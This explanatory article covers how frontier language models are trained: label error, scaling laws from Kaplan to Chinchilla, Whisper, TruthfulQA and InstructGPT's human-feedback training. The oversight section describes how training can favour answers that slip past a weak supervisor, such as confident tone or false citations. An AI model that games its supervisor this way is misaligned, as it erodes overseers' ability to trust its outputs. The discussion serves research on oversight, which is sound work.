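# Direct scaling and supervisory correction in the training of frontier AI models

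## Labels, supervisors and the two approaches

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from examples. In training, a program compares the model's output with a label, a signal that stands for the right output, then adjusts the model's parameters (the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour) so that the next attempt comes closer. Labels are easy to get when anyone can see what the right output is, but much harder to get for a long proof, a legal opinion or ten thousand lines of code, because the people supplying them often cannot tell whether the work is right.

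Developers can improve a model under those conditions in two broad ways. In direct scaling, they train with more parameters, data and computing power, and use the available labels largely as they are. In supervisory correction, a supervisor (a person, another model or a program) rewrites, criticizes or grades the model's outputs. Neither term is standard, and most real systems mix the two approaches. The distinction is useful mainly because they fail for different reasons. Direct scaling fails when the model learns the mistakes in its labels, and supervisory correction fails when the supervisor cannot detect the mistakes in the model's outputs.

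### Where labels come from

A model is trained in several stages, and what counts as a label differs between them. In pretraining, the model processes billions or trillions of examples from across the internet and predicts each next word from the words before it. (Strictly, it predicts tokens, which are words or fragments of words.) The label is the word that actually follows. Training lowers the loss, −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to that word. The loss is 0.69 when p = 0.5 and 4.6 when p = 0.01. Nobody has to write or check these labels specially, so developers can use very large numbers of them.

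A next-word label can be correct for one task and wrong for another. If a web page contains the sentence "Astronauts can see the Great Wall of China from the Moon", then "Moon" is the correct next word after "from the", even though the sentence is false. Ground truth is the correct label for a given task, which may differ from the label that a supervisor or dataset supplies. The web page is ground truth for predicting web text, but not for answering a question about the Great Wall.

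Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues training on a smaller set of example answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of a developer training a general model further on radiological images. For a chatbot, the label is a complete answer, and the loss is usually the same as before, computed word by word. Someone has to produce that answer, and people can demonstrate only what they can do. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) point out in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, a DeepMind research agenda, that this is why learning from demonstrations does not typically take a system far beyond human performance.

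In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answer instead of being given an example, and receives a numerical reward. Training makes high-reward answers more probable. The label is the reward, or a comparison between two answers from which the reward is derived. It may come from a person, from a reward model that developers fit to people's comparisons (reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF), or from a verifier, such as a program that runs the model's code against tests. The supervisor has to produce the label after the model answers, whereas in pretraining and SFT the label already exists, and the answer may be unlike any the supervisor has judged before.

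According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, improvements since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training (everything after pretraining, including SFT and RL) and from extra computing power at the time of use, rather than from larger models alone. Post-training is also the labour-intensive stage, although artificial data now reduces some of the work. So a current model's ability probably depends more than an earlier model's on labels that people or programs made on purpose.

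### Random and systematic error

Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions*, a list of open problems, writes R* for the ground-truth signal and R for the fallible signal that training uses. The pattern of the difference, R − R*, is what matters. Random errors are label mistakes that are independent from case to case. Systematic errors recur on the same kind of case, so a model can learn them.

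Suppose that five people label the same yes/no questions, that each is right 75% of the time, and that the majority decides. If they err independently, the majority is right whenever at least three of them are. The probabilities of exactly three, four and five correct votes are:

- three: 10 × 0.75³ × 0.25² = 0.26367
- four: 5 × 0.75⁴ × 0.25 = 0.39551
- five: 0.75⁵ = 0.23730

They add up to 0.89648, so the majority is right 89.6% of the time, although no single labeller does better than 75%. With eleven labellers the figure rises to 96.6%.

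Now suppose that all five labellers get the same quarter of the questions wrong, perhaps because of a popular misconception. Each is still right 75% of the time, but all five now vote for the right answer on three quarters of the questions and the wrong one on the rest. The majority vote is therefore also right 75% of the time, and five hundred such labellers would do no better. Worse, the votes look more trustworthy than before because the labellers always agree.

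In practice, labellers' errors are partly shared and partly independent. If all five labellers make the same mistake on one question in ten, and err independently on the rest so that each is 75% accurate overall, the majority is right 86.8% of the time. Adding more labellers pushes this towards 90% but never past it, because more labels reduce only random error, and correcting systematic error requires a different or better labeller.

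Systematic labelling errors are probably common. Many mistakes caused by haste, boredom or inattention may be independent, but *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) warns that mistakes can correlate across annotators. It adds that some knowledge workers now hand their tasks to chatbots, which would give separate labellers a common source of error. Replacing the people with several language models does not make the errors independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models share errors, more so when they are individually accurate or come from the same developer.

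### What direct scaling assumes

Direct scaling works only if label errors are close enough to random that more labels average them out, or if a capable model generalizes past the errors that remain.

The averaging also works with only one label per question. Suppose a random 25% of the labels are wrong in a large set of yes/no questions. A model that minimizes −log p on this data does best by giving the correct answer a probability of 0.75, because that is how often the correct label appears on similar questions. If the developer then takes the more likely answer each time, the model can in the ideal case be right on every question, even though only 75% of its labels were correct. *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017) finds that, in practice, the correct label has to remain the most likely one by at least a small margin. *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label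 Noise* (2022) gives a theoretical guarantee for errors spread evenly across the wrong labels, provided that the model's estimated probabilities converge to the true ones as the amount of data grows. It leaves errors that depend on the individual case to future work.

Those are the errors that matter most when the labeller is less able than the model, because a weak labeller's mistakes tend to be concentrated on hard questions. If the wrong labels are all on one recognizable kind of question, the same arithmetic that helped the model above makes it answer those questions wrongly with near certainty.

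The hope that a model will still do better than its labels rests on what it learned in pretraining. In the OpenAI paper *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) argue that a model that can generate complicated code should also have some internal representation of whether that code does what the user asked. If so, the labels only have to bring out a skill the model already has, and incomplete or flawed labels may be enough for that.

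The same paper also raises the opposite possibility, that the model could learn to imitate its supervisor, errors included, because the training objective rewards imitation. EleutherAI, a research group, notes that a model can in principle reach a lower training loss by learning the supervisor's inaccuracies along with the task.

Much therefore depends on whether the task or the labeller's errors are easier to learn. Ansh, in *scalable oversight and weak to strong generalization*, a LessWrong post, allows that the underlying structure of the data might be easier to learn than the labeller's biases. That seems plausible for scattered, idiosyncratic mistakes but is less reassuring for regular ones. Greater scale does not obviously help, because a larger model can represent both the task and the mistakes more accurately. Anthropic compares the situation to a student who takes tests from a less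 intelligent teacher and learns to write answers that earn high marks, even when the student knows they are flawed.

Training a model only on easy tasks, where reliable labels exist, avoids teaching it the labeller's errors on hard tasks. But this approach depends more on the model generalizing its skill from easy tasks to hard ones.

### What supervisory correction assumes

A supervisor is often weaker than the model whose work it reads, but its interventions can still help if judging or improving an answer is easier than producing one. Leike and colleagues explicitly assumed in their agenda that judging is easier for many tasks, though not all. They counted judging as easier if it took less labour, fewer insights, or less computation in the sense of complexity theory.

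Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 3,233 takes a search, but checking the proposal 53 × 61 takes one multiplication. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) argues that evaluation is generally easier than generation because generation involves searching a vast space of possibilities and evaluation does not. *The Future of Facts* (2026) identifies a second reason, familiar from human memory, where people recognize a name on a list more easily than they recall it unprompted.

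When a question has exactly one correct answer, anyone who can produce that answer can also check a candidate by comparing the two. Someone who can only check may have to go through candidates one by one until they find the right one. Under the standard but unproven conjecture that P ≠ NP, some problems have solutions that can be checked quickly but not found quickly.

The supervisor also does not have to be especially good. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, and a supervisor who could not have answered any of them accepts 90% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones. The accepted set then contains 54 right answers and 12 wrong ones, so about 82% are right, up from 60%. Any supervisor who accepts right answers at a higher rate than wrong ones raises the share that are right. Similarly, a supervisor who rewrites answers has to fix more than they break.

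The assumption that checking an answer is easier than producing one has exceptions. A supervisor judging a bare "yes" or "no" more or less has to work out the answer, so checking saves no work. Leike and colleagues concede this, but reply that checking becomes the easier task again once the supervisor also demands an explanation. When a task has many correct answers, checking one can be harder than producing one. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) gives an example from graph theory, where a graph is a set of points with lines between them. Someone can produce two graphs with different structures by drawing them with different numbers of lines. Checking whether an arbitrary pair has different structures may require looking for a way to match up their points, which can be far more work.

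For essays, advice and other work with no exact check, the supervisor's verdict is approximate. *Rubric Curriculum RL* notes that selecting answers by such a verdict raises their expected quality but does not guarantee that any of them is correct.

A supervisor can become less reliable over the course of training than in a single round of checking. The 12 wrong answers in the example above earned the same reward as the 54 right ones. If those 12 share a feature, such as a confident tone or a plausible but false citation, training makes that feature more frequent, and the supervisor's 30% error rate on the earlier answers no longer applies to the new ones. A supervisor who copes well with ordinary mistakes may do badly with answers that training has selected for getting past that supervisor. Systematic error is therefore as much a problem for supervisory correction as for direct scaling. If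 supervisory correction has an advantage, it is that people may make fewer errors when judging answers than when producing them.

### Mixtures

Scalable oversight usually means methods of supervising work that people cannot reliably judge. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines the underlying problem as how to oversee a system that may be better than its overseers at most of what the task requires. Anthropic counts reliance on generalization from imperfect labels as a form of scalable oversight, whereas Burns and colleagues reserve the term for methods that strengthen the supervisor.

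People who work on these methods expect to combine them, whatever terms they use. *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*, a post from OpenAI's former Superalignment team, describes several ways to do so. In one, people compare a model's answers with AI assistance, which is supervisory correction. The developer then trains the most capable model available as a reward model on those comparisons and relies on it to generalize past the mistakes that the assistance did not prevent, which is much closer to direct scaling. The post cautions that this last step is a "leap of faith on generalization" when nobody can check the result, and suggests that generalization might instead be used to validate a model trained by other means. Ansh goes further and argues that researchers should treat the two approaches as a single line of research. In one hybrid from Ansh's post, raters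 record how confident they are in each comparison, so that the developer can train only on the confident ones.

Direct scaling and supervisory correction are two ends of a range. Pretraining on web text is near one end, and an editor who rewrites every answer is near the other. RLHF falls in between, because people judge some answers and a reward model extends their judgements to many answers that nobody reads. To place a system on this range, it helps to ask who makes the labels and what happens when a label is wrong. For web text, the people who wrote the pages make the labels, and the model tends to learn their mistakes unless other pages outweigh them. For code that a program tests automatically, whoever wrote the tests has in effect made every label in advance, and code with a fault that the tests miss earns full reward each time.

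## GPT-3 to GPT-4.5: larger models trained on ordinary text

Pretraining on ordinary text is the purest form of direct scaling because the labels come from the text itself. A page of 1,000 tokens gives 999 labelled examples, one for each token after the first. OpenAI trained GPT-3, its 2020 language model, on 300 billion tokens. A person writing one label per second without a break would need about 9,500 years to write that many labels.

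People still influence the labels when they choose the text. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used web pages linked from Reddit, and kept only links with at least three points from other users, as a rough sign that somebody had found the page worthwhile. This is very weak supervision, because it accepts or rejects whole documents and nobody corrects the sentences inside them.

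### The first scaling law

Kaplan and his co-authors, most of them at OpenAI, wanted to know how the loss falls as training grows. They trained Transformers, the type of neural network behind nearly all large language models, with up to 1.5 billion parameters and on up to 23 billion tokens. As long as data and computing power were plentiful, the loss followed a power law in the number of parameters N:

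L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076, where N_c is a constant.

Doubling the parameters multiplied the loss by 2^−0.076, or about 0.95. Doubling the amount of data multiplied it by 2^−0.095, or about 0.94. Details such as the number of layers had little effect on the loss.

A 5% reduction is a small gain for twice the parameters, and each further doubling costs more. But the gain is predictable, so a developer can estimate the result of an expensive training run from several cheap ones. The power law is purely empirical. *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?*, a 2025 paper, still describes the reason for it as unclear.

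Kaplan and colleagues also worked out how to divide a fixed compute budget between model size and training data. Training takes roughly C = 6ND arithmetic operations, where D is the number of tokens, so for a given C, a larger model means a shorter run. They recommended using most of any increase in compute for a larger model, with N growing as C^0.73 and D only as C^0.27. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, notes that this looks odd at first, since the loss has a larger exponent for data than for model size. The explanation is a third exponent, for the part of the loss that comes from stopping early. That part shrinks with the number of training steps to the power 0.76, ten times the exponent for model size, so a fairly short run removes most of it. After that, extra parameters reduce the loss more than extra steps do.

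### GPT-3

OpenAI followed this advice with GPT-3. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) describes eight models trained on 300 billion tokens each. The largest had 175 billion parameters, ten times more than any earlier model of its type, excluding sparse models, which use only some of their parameters at a time. The loss followed the predicted curve, with at most a slight deviation, over two more orders of magnitude of computing power.

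GPT-3 could do tasks that nobody had trained it to do. This was more striking than its lower loss, which probably would not have persuaded many people on its own. The researchers put a few examples of a task into the prompt, typically 10 to 100, and the model continued the pattern without any change to its parameters. It scored 71.2% this way on the trivia questions in TriviaQA, compared with 60.5% for a smaller model fine-tuned for question answering and 68.0% for a fine-tuned system that could also look up documents. On LAMBADA, which tests predicting the last word of a passage, GPT-3 raised the record from 68.0% to 86.4%. Critics had recently cited slow progress on that test as a sign that more hardware and data were "not the path forward".

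Average accuracy on 42 benchmarks rose with model size, and fastest when the prompt contained examples. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) summarizes a workshop on GPT-3. Participants found it remarkable that such abilities came merely from a larger model and more data, and several expected the trend to continue.

GPT-3's results were uneven. On Natural Questions, which consists of real search queries, it scored 29.9%, compared with 36.6% for a fine-tuned model. It also did little better than chance at judging whether one sentence implies another. A bug had left some benchmark questions in the training data, but when Brown and colleagues re-scored the model on only the questions that did not overlap with the training text, the difference was negligible in most cases.

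"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners", the 2020 paper that introduced GPT-3, also expressed less confidence in pure scaling than many of its readers had. It predicted that the approach would hit limits, partly because next-word prediction gives every token equal weight, regardless of how much it matters in the sentence. It suggested learning the objective from people as one way forward. OpenAI did this within two years, and people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human feedback to those of the full GPT-3.

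### Chinchilla and the loss that scale cannot remove

Other developers copied GPT-3's proportions. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters and a model from Microsoft and Nvidia had 530 billion, but the developers trained both on about 300 billion tokens or slightly fewer. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) concluded that these models were far too large for the computing power used to train them. The DeepMind team trained over 400 models and found that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion. Given ten times the computing power, the earlier rule was to make the model about 5.5 times larger and use 1.8 times the data, while the new rule was to increase both about 3.2 times.

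The disagreement came largely from how Kaplan's team handled the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the parameters. Developers normally reduce this rate as training goes on. Kaplan's team used the same schedule for every run and measured the loss for shorter training lengths partway through, before the rate had come down. Those losses were higher than a run planned to that length would have reached, which contributed to the mistaken preference for larger models over more data. Many of the team's models were also very small, with under 100 million parameters, and the trend bends slightly as models grow.

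DeepMind tested the new rule by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, using about as much compute as it had used to train Gopher. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects, compared with Gopher's 60.0%. It also took less compute to run because it was a quarter of Gopher's size.

The same paper contains a formula for the loss:

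L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

The second term is the loss added by having only N parameters, and the third is the loss added by having only D tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and tokens. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI, an institute that studies trends in AI, later re-estimated the constants. They did not have the original data, so they reconstructed 240 of the training runs from the positions and colours of the points in a published chart.

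| | E | A | α | B | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.69 | 406.4 | 0.34 | 410.7 | 0.28 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.8172 | 482.01 | 0.3478 | 2085.43 | 0.3658 |

The published constants fitted the reconstructed data badly for two reasons. Rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 inflates the data term by about 13% at typical dataset sizes. The original team also confirmed that the fitting program had stopped before reaching the best solution. On balance, the correction strengthened the practical advice. DeepMind's faulty fit implied about 70 tokens per parameter, which disagreed with the paper's other two methods. The corrected fit gives about 20, the ratio DeepMind had used for Chinchilla.

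Take Chinchilla itself, with N = 70 billion and D = 1.4 trillion. Epoch's constants give:

- irreducible loss: E = 1.8172
- parameter term: 482.01 / (7 × 10¹⁰)^0.3478 = 0.0815
- data term: 2085.43 / (1.4 × 10¹²)^0.3658 = 0.0752

The total is 1.974. For Gopher, the parameter term is smaller (0.0503) but the data term is much larger (0.1321), giving a total of 2.000.

If a developer uses ten times Chinchilla's training compute and splits the increase evenly between parameters and tokens, the predicted loss falls from 1.974 to 1.921. Another factor of ten lowers it to 1.886. Even infinite compute would lower it only to 1.817, which is the value of E and 92% of Chinchilla's loss. A loss of 1.974 means that the model gives the actual next token a probability of about 14% on (geometric) average, while a perfect predictor would give it about 16%.

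E does not shrink with scale because text is partly unpredictable. After "The train was late because of", a writer might blame snow, a strike or a signal failure, and the words so far do not settle which. Even the best possible predictor, which gives each continuation its true frequency, incurs some loss, just as no predictor of a fair coin can get an average loss below 0.69. A developer can change E by choosing different text. A model whose loss reached E would still assign false sentences the probability with which people write them, so E does not measure falsehood.

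The Chinchilla formula is only an approximation. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a different form, whose errors in extrapolating to larger models were about a third as large on one collection of training runs. Such curves seem good enough for forecasting a single developer's next run. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had predicted GPT-4's final loss by fitting a curve with a constant term like E to runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power.

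### Whisper: scale against noisy labels

Speech recognition is a better test than web text of whether scale overcomes wrong labels, because a transcript can be wrong about what the speaker said, while the next word on a page is correct by definition. In *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022) trained OpenAI's Whisper on 680,000 hours of audio with whatever transcripts came with it on the internet. A dataset that combined seven carefully checked ones had only 5,140 hours.

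The team thought accuracy might level off at the quality of the transcripts, or larger models might learn the quirks of the data and do worse on other recordings. The results showed neither problem. Larger models did better at multilingual recognition, translation and language identification. English recognition levelled off, but the team attributed this to its approaching human accuracy. On 25 recordings, professional transcribers working without software beat Whisper by only a fraction of a percentage point.

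Whisper's advantage over other systems was largest on recordings unlike those they had trained on. Whisper and a conventional model trained on LibriSpeech, a set of carefully transcribed audiobooks, both got 2.7% of the words wrong on LibriSpeech, but on other datasets Whisper made 55.2% fewer errors on average. Each increase in Whisper's training data reduced errors, but by less each time. The English word error rate was 30.5% with 3,405 hours of audio, 10.9% with 54,486 hours and 9.9% with the full set. For other languages, the rates were 92.4%, 36.4% and 29.2%.

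This is good evidence that a large, varied dataset with sloppy labels can train a better model than a small, clean one. It is weaker evidence that the errors did no harm, because the audio was far more varied as well as more plentiful, and nobody had 680,000 hours of perfect transcripts for comparison.

The errors that clearly did harm were systematic. Many online transcripts are the output of older speech recognition software, and a model trained on them learns to reproduce that software's errors, such as missing commas. Radford and colleagues wrote filters to remove these transcripts, then inspected the sources with high error rates by hand. Whisper also invented names for speakers, because many transcripts include names that cannot be determined from the audio. Brief further training on transcripts without names fixed this. They discovered another error only after training, when Whisper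 translated Welsh unusually badly even though the dataset supposedly had 9,000 hours of Welsh speech with English translations. Most of that speech was English that the language detector had misclassified.

Whisper mixes direct scaling and supervisory correction more than its reputation suggests. Scale compensated for the scattered mistakes, but people and filters had to find the recurring ones. They corrected the dataset rather than the model's answers, which is much less work than reading outputs one by one.

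### TruthfulQA: common errors in the text

Popular misconceptions are harder to filter out than machine-made transcripts because they are scattered throughout ordinary writing. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a false belief, in areas such as health, law and superstition. A model that predicts text well should repeat these beliefs. Lin, Hilton and Evans call false answers that the training objective rewards "imitative falsehoods".

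TruthfulQA found that larger models were generally less truthful in each of the families tested. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model gave the true but unhelpful answer that a mirror is a piece of glass that reflects light. The largest answered that you will have seven years of bad luck. In GPT-Neo/J, a family of open models similar to GPT-3, the largest model was 17% less truthful than one 60 times smaller. The best result came from the full GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthful answers, which was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a human participant.

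There are two reasons to doubt this trend. The first is that an answer such as "No comment" counted as truthful, which favours small models that say little, and the larger models gave more informative answers. But the larger models also did worse on a multiple-choice version, where evasion was impossible, although no model did significantly better than guessing on it. The second and more serious reason is that 437 of the questions had been tried on the largest GPT-3, and those it consistently got right were removed, which lowers the score of the model that is supposed to show the effect.

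The selection of questions cannot be the whole explanation, because GPT-Neo/J showed the same trend and played no part in the selection. TruthfulQA also changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia, and larger models did better on these versions. Rephrasing the original questions made little difference. Imitation of false claims in the training text therefore seems the most likely cause of many of the errors, at least in the models of 2021.

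On a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA without examples in the prompt, Chinchilla scored 43.6% and Gopher 29.5%, even though DeepMind trained both on similar text and neither on human feedback. With ten examples, Chinchilla reached 66.7%. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that better modelling of the text can by itself improve truthfulness substantially, in contrast with what Lin and colleagues had found. These later results do not fit easily with the simple account that a better predictor of human text should repeat more human errors.

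A possible explanation is that the web contains debunkings as well as myths, and a better model may recognize more often that a question about mirrors and luck comes from someone who wants the facts. The large gain from ten examples fits this explanation, because ten answers can show the model what kind of answer to give but cannot teach it much about health or law. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 also fits, since GPT-4 was only slightly better than GPT-3.5 on TruthfulQA before human feedback and improved a great deal afterwards. The inverse trend of 2021 therefore does not look like a general law. However, next-word labels still do not mark which statements are true, so a model that can produce the right answer can still give the popular one.

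### The argument over further scaling

The classic case for scaling is "The Bitter Lesson", a 2019 essay by Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning. Sutton argued that researchers repeatedly build their own knowledge into AI systems, which helps at first, but that these systems are later outperformed by general methods that make better use of growing computing power. In chess, deep search beat programs built around human understanding of the game. Sutton saw the same pattern in Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

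GPT-3 and Whisper look like two more examples of Sutton's lesson, but in a September 2025 interview he doubted that language models follow it at all, because they depend on human knowledge. He expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them. The general methods he had in mind were search and learning, neither of which requires text written by people. His essay is also a list of successes, so it gives a reason to bet on methods that can use more computing power, but it cannot be used to predict when a particular method will run out of something else, such as data.

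Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and co-wrote the GPT-3 and Whisper papers, said in December 2024 that pretraining as the field knew it would end, because computing power keeps growing while there is only one internet. Speaking at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, he called data the fossil fuel of AI. In November 2025 he described 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling that was giving way to an age of research. He doubted that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform what models can do, and said that models generalize much worse than people.

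The shortage of data is real but perhaps less pressing than is often claimed. Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that people have written about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text, after adjusting for quality and repetition. Under the Chinchilla rule of 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough to train a model with 15 trillion parameters, which would take about 46,000 times as much computation as training Chinchilla. Developers may hit the limit sooner because they often train smaller models on far more text than the rule recommends, to make them cheaper to use. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per parameter.

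Sutskever's doubt about the value of another hundredfold is harder to assess, because scaling laws predict a model's loss, not its usefulness. By the formula above, Chinchilla's loss is only 0.026 lower than Gopher's, yet it scored 7.6 points higher on MMLU, so small reductions in loss can matter. Whether they justify the cost depends on what else the same money would buy, and by late 2024 developers had an alternative.

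### GPT-4.5 and the turn to smaller runs

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and called it its largest and best model for chat. The company presented it as a step forward in scaling up pretraining, and claimed broader knowledge, fewer invented facts and responses closer to what users want. The main change was a larger pretraining run, but GPT-4.5 is not a pure example of direct scaling, because OpenAI also used SFT and RLHF, much as it had for its predecessor, GPT-4o.

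OpenAI published the comparison that made people doubt the approach. Its o3-mini, which the company described as a small model, had learned through reinforcement learning to write out long chains of reasoning before answering. These are OpenAI's own figures, in per cent, with o3-mini set to high effort where OpenAI offered the choice:

| Test | GPT-4.5 | GPT-4o | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 36.7 | 9.3 | 87.3 |
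| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 71.4 | 53.6 | 79.7 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 38.0 | 30.7 | 61.0 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 62.5 | 38.2 | 15.0 |

GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o on all of these tests, so the larger training run clearly helped, most of all where success depends on remembering facts. The small reasoning model, o3-mini, scored far higher than GPT-4.5 on mathematics and code, where a model can work its way to an answer. OpenAI charged $75 per million input tokens for GPT-4.5 and $1.10 for o3-mini. It withdrew GPT-4.5 from its developer service in July 2025.

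This comparison was arguably unfair, because GPT-4.5 had no similar training in reasoning. OpenAI argued that pretraining and reasoning complement each other, and that a more knowledgeable model would be a better starting point for reinforcement learning. The table is consistent with that argument, but it suggests that in early 2025 spending on reasoning improved performance more than the same spending on size.

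OpenAI seems to have drawn the same conclusion. In September 2025, Epoch AI argued that GPT-5 had probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which would make it the first main GPT model to use less than its predecessor. This comparison is an estimate, because OpenAI has published neither model's size nor its training compute. Epoch thought OpenAI had chosen reinforcement learning on a smaller model because it offered larger gains for the money and could be ready sooner. Epoch also expected the reversal to be temporary, because a larger model would become attractive again once developers had scaled up reinforcement learning as far as was practical on a small one, and new data centres would make the larger model affordable.

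Two months later, Google offered some support for a return to pretraining. Oriol Vinyals, a leader of its Gemini project and a co-author of the Chinchilla paper, credited the improvement in Gemini 3 to better pretraining and better post-training, and said he saw no barrier to further progress. But pretraining can improve through cleaner data or a more efficient design as well as through a larger run, and Google did not publish the model's size.

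It is still uncertain in late 2026 whether the leading developers have returned to larger pretraining runs. Interest has not moved back to pretraining alone. In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, a discussion hosted by Patel (2026), Charlie O'Neill, the head of model training at Baseten, described the current recipe as the Transformer plus reinforcement learning and talked about expanding the environments in which models practise tasks. His account is consistent with pretraining runs that are growing, shrinking or staying the same size. Epoch's forecast and Vinyals's remarks make growth plausible, but confirming it would require parameter and token counts for successive models.

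## InstructGPT: a large model trained on human comparisons

GPT-3 learned to continue text, which was often not what its users wanted. When researchers at OpenAI asked it in French for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, it replied with three more story ideas, as if continuing a list of writing exercises. InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained further on human judgements, responded to the same request by starting the story.

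*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI to label the data, after testing whether they could recognize sensitive content and whether their rankings matched the researchers' own. Most of the prompts came from customers trying out earlier versions of the model, and over 96% of the data was in English.

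### Demonstrations, comparisons and reinforcement learning

First, the contractors wrote example answers, and OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on a set covering about 13,000 prompts. The loss on held-out examples stopped improving after one pass through the data, but OpenAI trained for 16 passes because people's ratings of the answers kept rising. The loss measured how well the model predicted the contractors' answers, which evidently did not fully capture how much people liked the model's own.

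Second, the contractors ranked the model's answers, between four and nine at a time, for about 33,000 prompts. OpenAI then trained a reward model with 6 billion parameters to reproduce the rankings. For a prompt x and an answer y, the reward model outputs one number, r(x, y). Its loss on a ranking of K answers is:

loss = −(1/P) × Σ log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

The sum runs over all P = K(K − 1)/2 pairs in the ranking. In each pair, y_w is the answer the labeller ranked higher and y_l is the one ranked lower. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) turns the difference in reward into a probability that the labeller prefers y_w. If the reward model scores y_w two points above y_l, that probability is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. If it scores y_w two points below y_l, the probability is 0.12 and the loss is 2.13.

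Ranking is an efficient way to collect comparisons, since a ranking of four answers gives six pairs and a ranking of nine gives 36. Because only differences in reward affect the loss, OpenAI shifted the scores so that the contractors' own example answers averaged zero.

Third, OpenAI trained the fine-tuned model by reinforcement learning on about 31,000 prompts, using an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO). The model writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and training maximizes:

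E[r(x, y) − β log(π_RL(y|x) / π_SFT(y|x))] + γ E[log π_RL(x)]

Here π_RL(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives to answer y, and π_SFT(y|x) is the probability that the starting model, from the first step, gives to it. The r(x, y) term is the reward. The β term penalizes drift from the starting model. The average drift is the KL divergence (Kullback–Leibler divergence), a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. The penalty matters because the reward model was trained only on answers like the starting model's, so its scores are less reliable on other answers.

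OpenAI set β to 0.02, which makes the penalty light. If training makes each of an answer's 100 tokens 15% more probable, the whole answer becomes about a million times more probable, and the penalty is 0.02 × log(1,000,000), or 0.28. Labellers would split 57 to 43 between two answers whose rewards differ by 0.28.

The γ term adds ordinary next-word training on GPT-3's original data, with γ = 27.8. Without it, the model became worse at tasks such as reading comprehension and translation, which Ouyang and colleagues call an "alignment tax". Adding this training mostly prevented the decline, but even making β one hundred times larger did not.

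Most of the human effort in this process went into the first two steps. Reinforcement learning used 256,000 answers, which the reward model scored without any contractor reading them, so InstructGPT counts as a mixture of supervisory correction and direct scaling.

### A small model against a large one

Labellers preferred the answers of the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of GPT-3, which is the same size, 85% of the time. When GPT-3 had a prompt with examples of how to follow instructions, the figure was 71%. The best-known result is that labellers also preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the full GPT-3, which has more than 100 times as many parameters. (The published chart ranks the models by how often each beat a common opponent, the fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model from the first step.)

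Reinforcement learning for the largest InstructGPT also took little compute, less than 2% of what OpenAI had used to pretrain GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for their customers' tasks, more work on aligning existing models was a better investment than training larger ones.

That conclusion seems right for 2022, but it concerns which answers people like, and the small model had not acquired the abilities of the large one. These are scores from the same paper, in per cent except for translation, which uses the BLEU scale of 0 to 100:

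| Test | GPT-3, 175B | InstructGPT, 1.3B | InstructGPT, 175B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (true and informative answers) | 25.1 | 28.5 | 68.9 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 79.1 | 55.9 | 82.0 |
| DROP (reading with arithmetic) | 35.3 | 23.9 | 33.3 |
| French-to-English translation | 39.9 | 27.7 | 36.8 |

The small InstructGPT scored far below GPT-3 on everything except TruthfulQA. Labellers probably preferred it in large part because it attempted the task, which GPT-3 often failed to do.

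The result is also a poor example of a weak supervisor improving a strong model. The 1.3-billion-parameter model learned from a 6-billion-parameter reward model, more than four times its size, and most of the knowledge in both came from pretraining. The 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT is a better example, because the same reward model supervised it.

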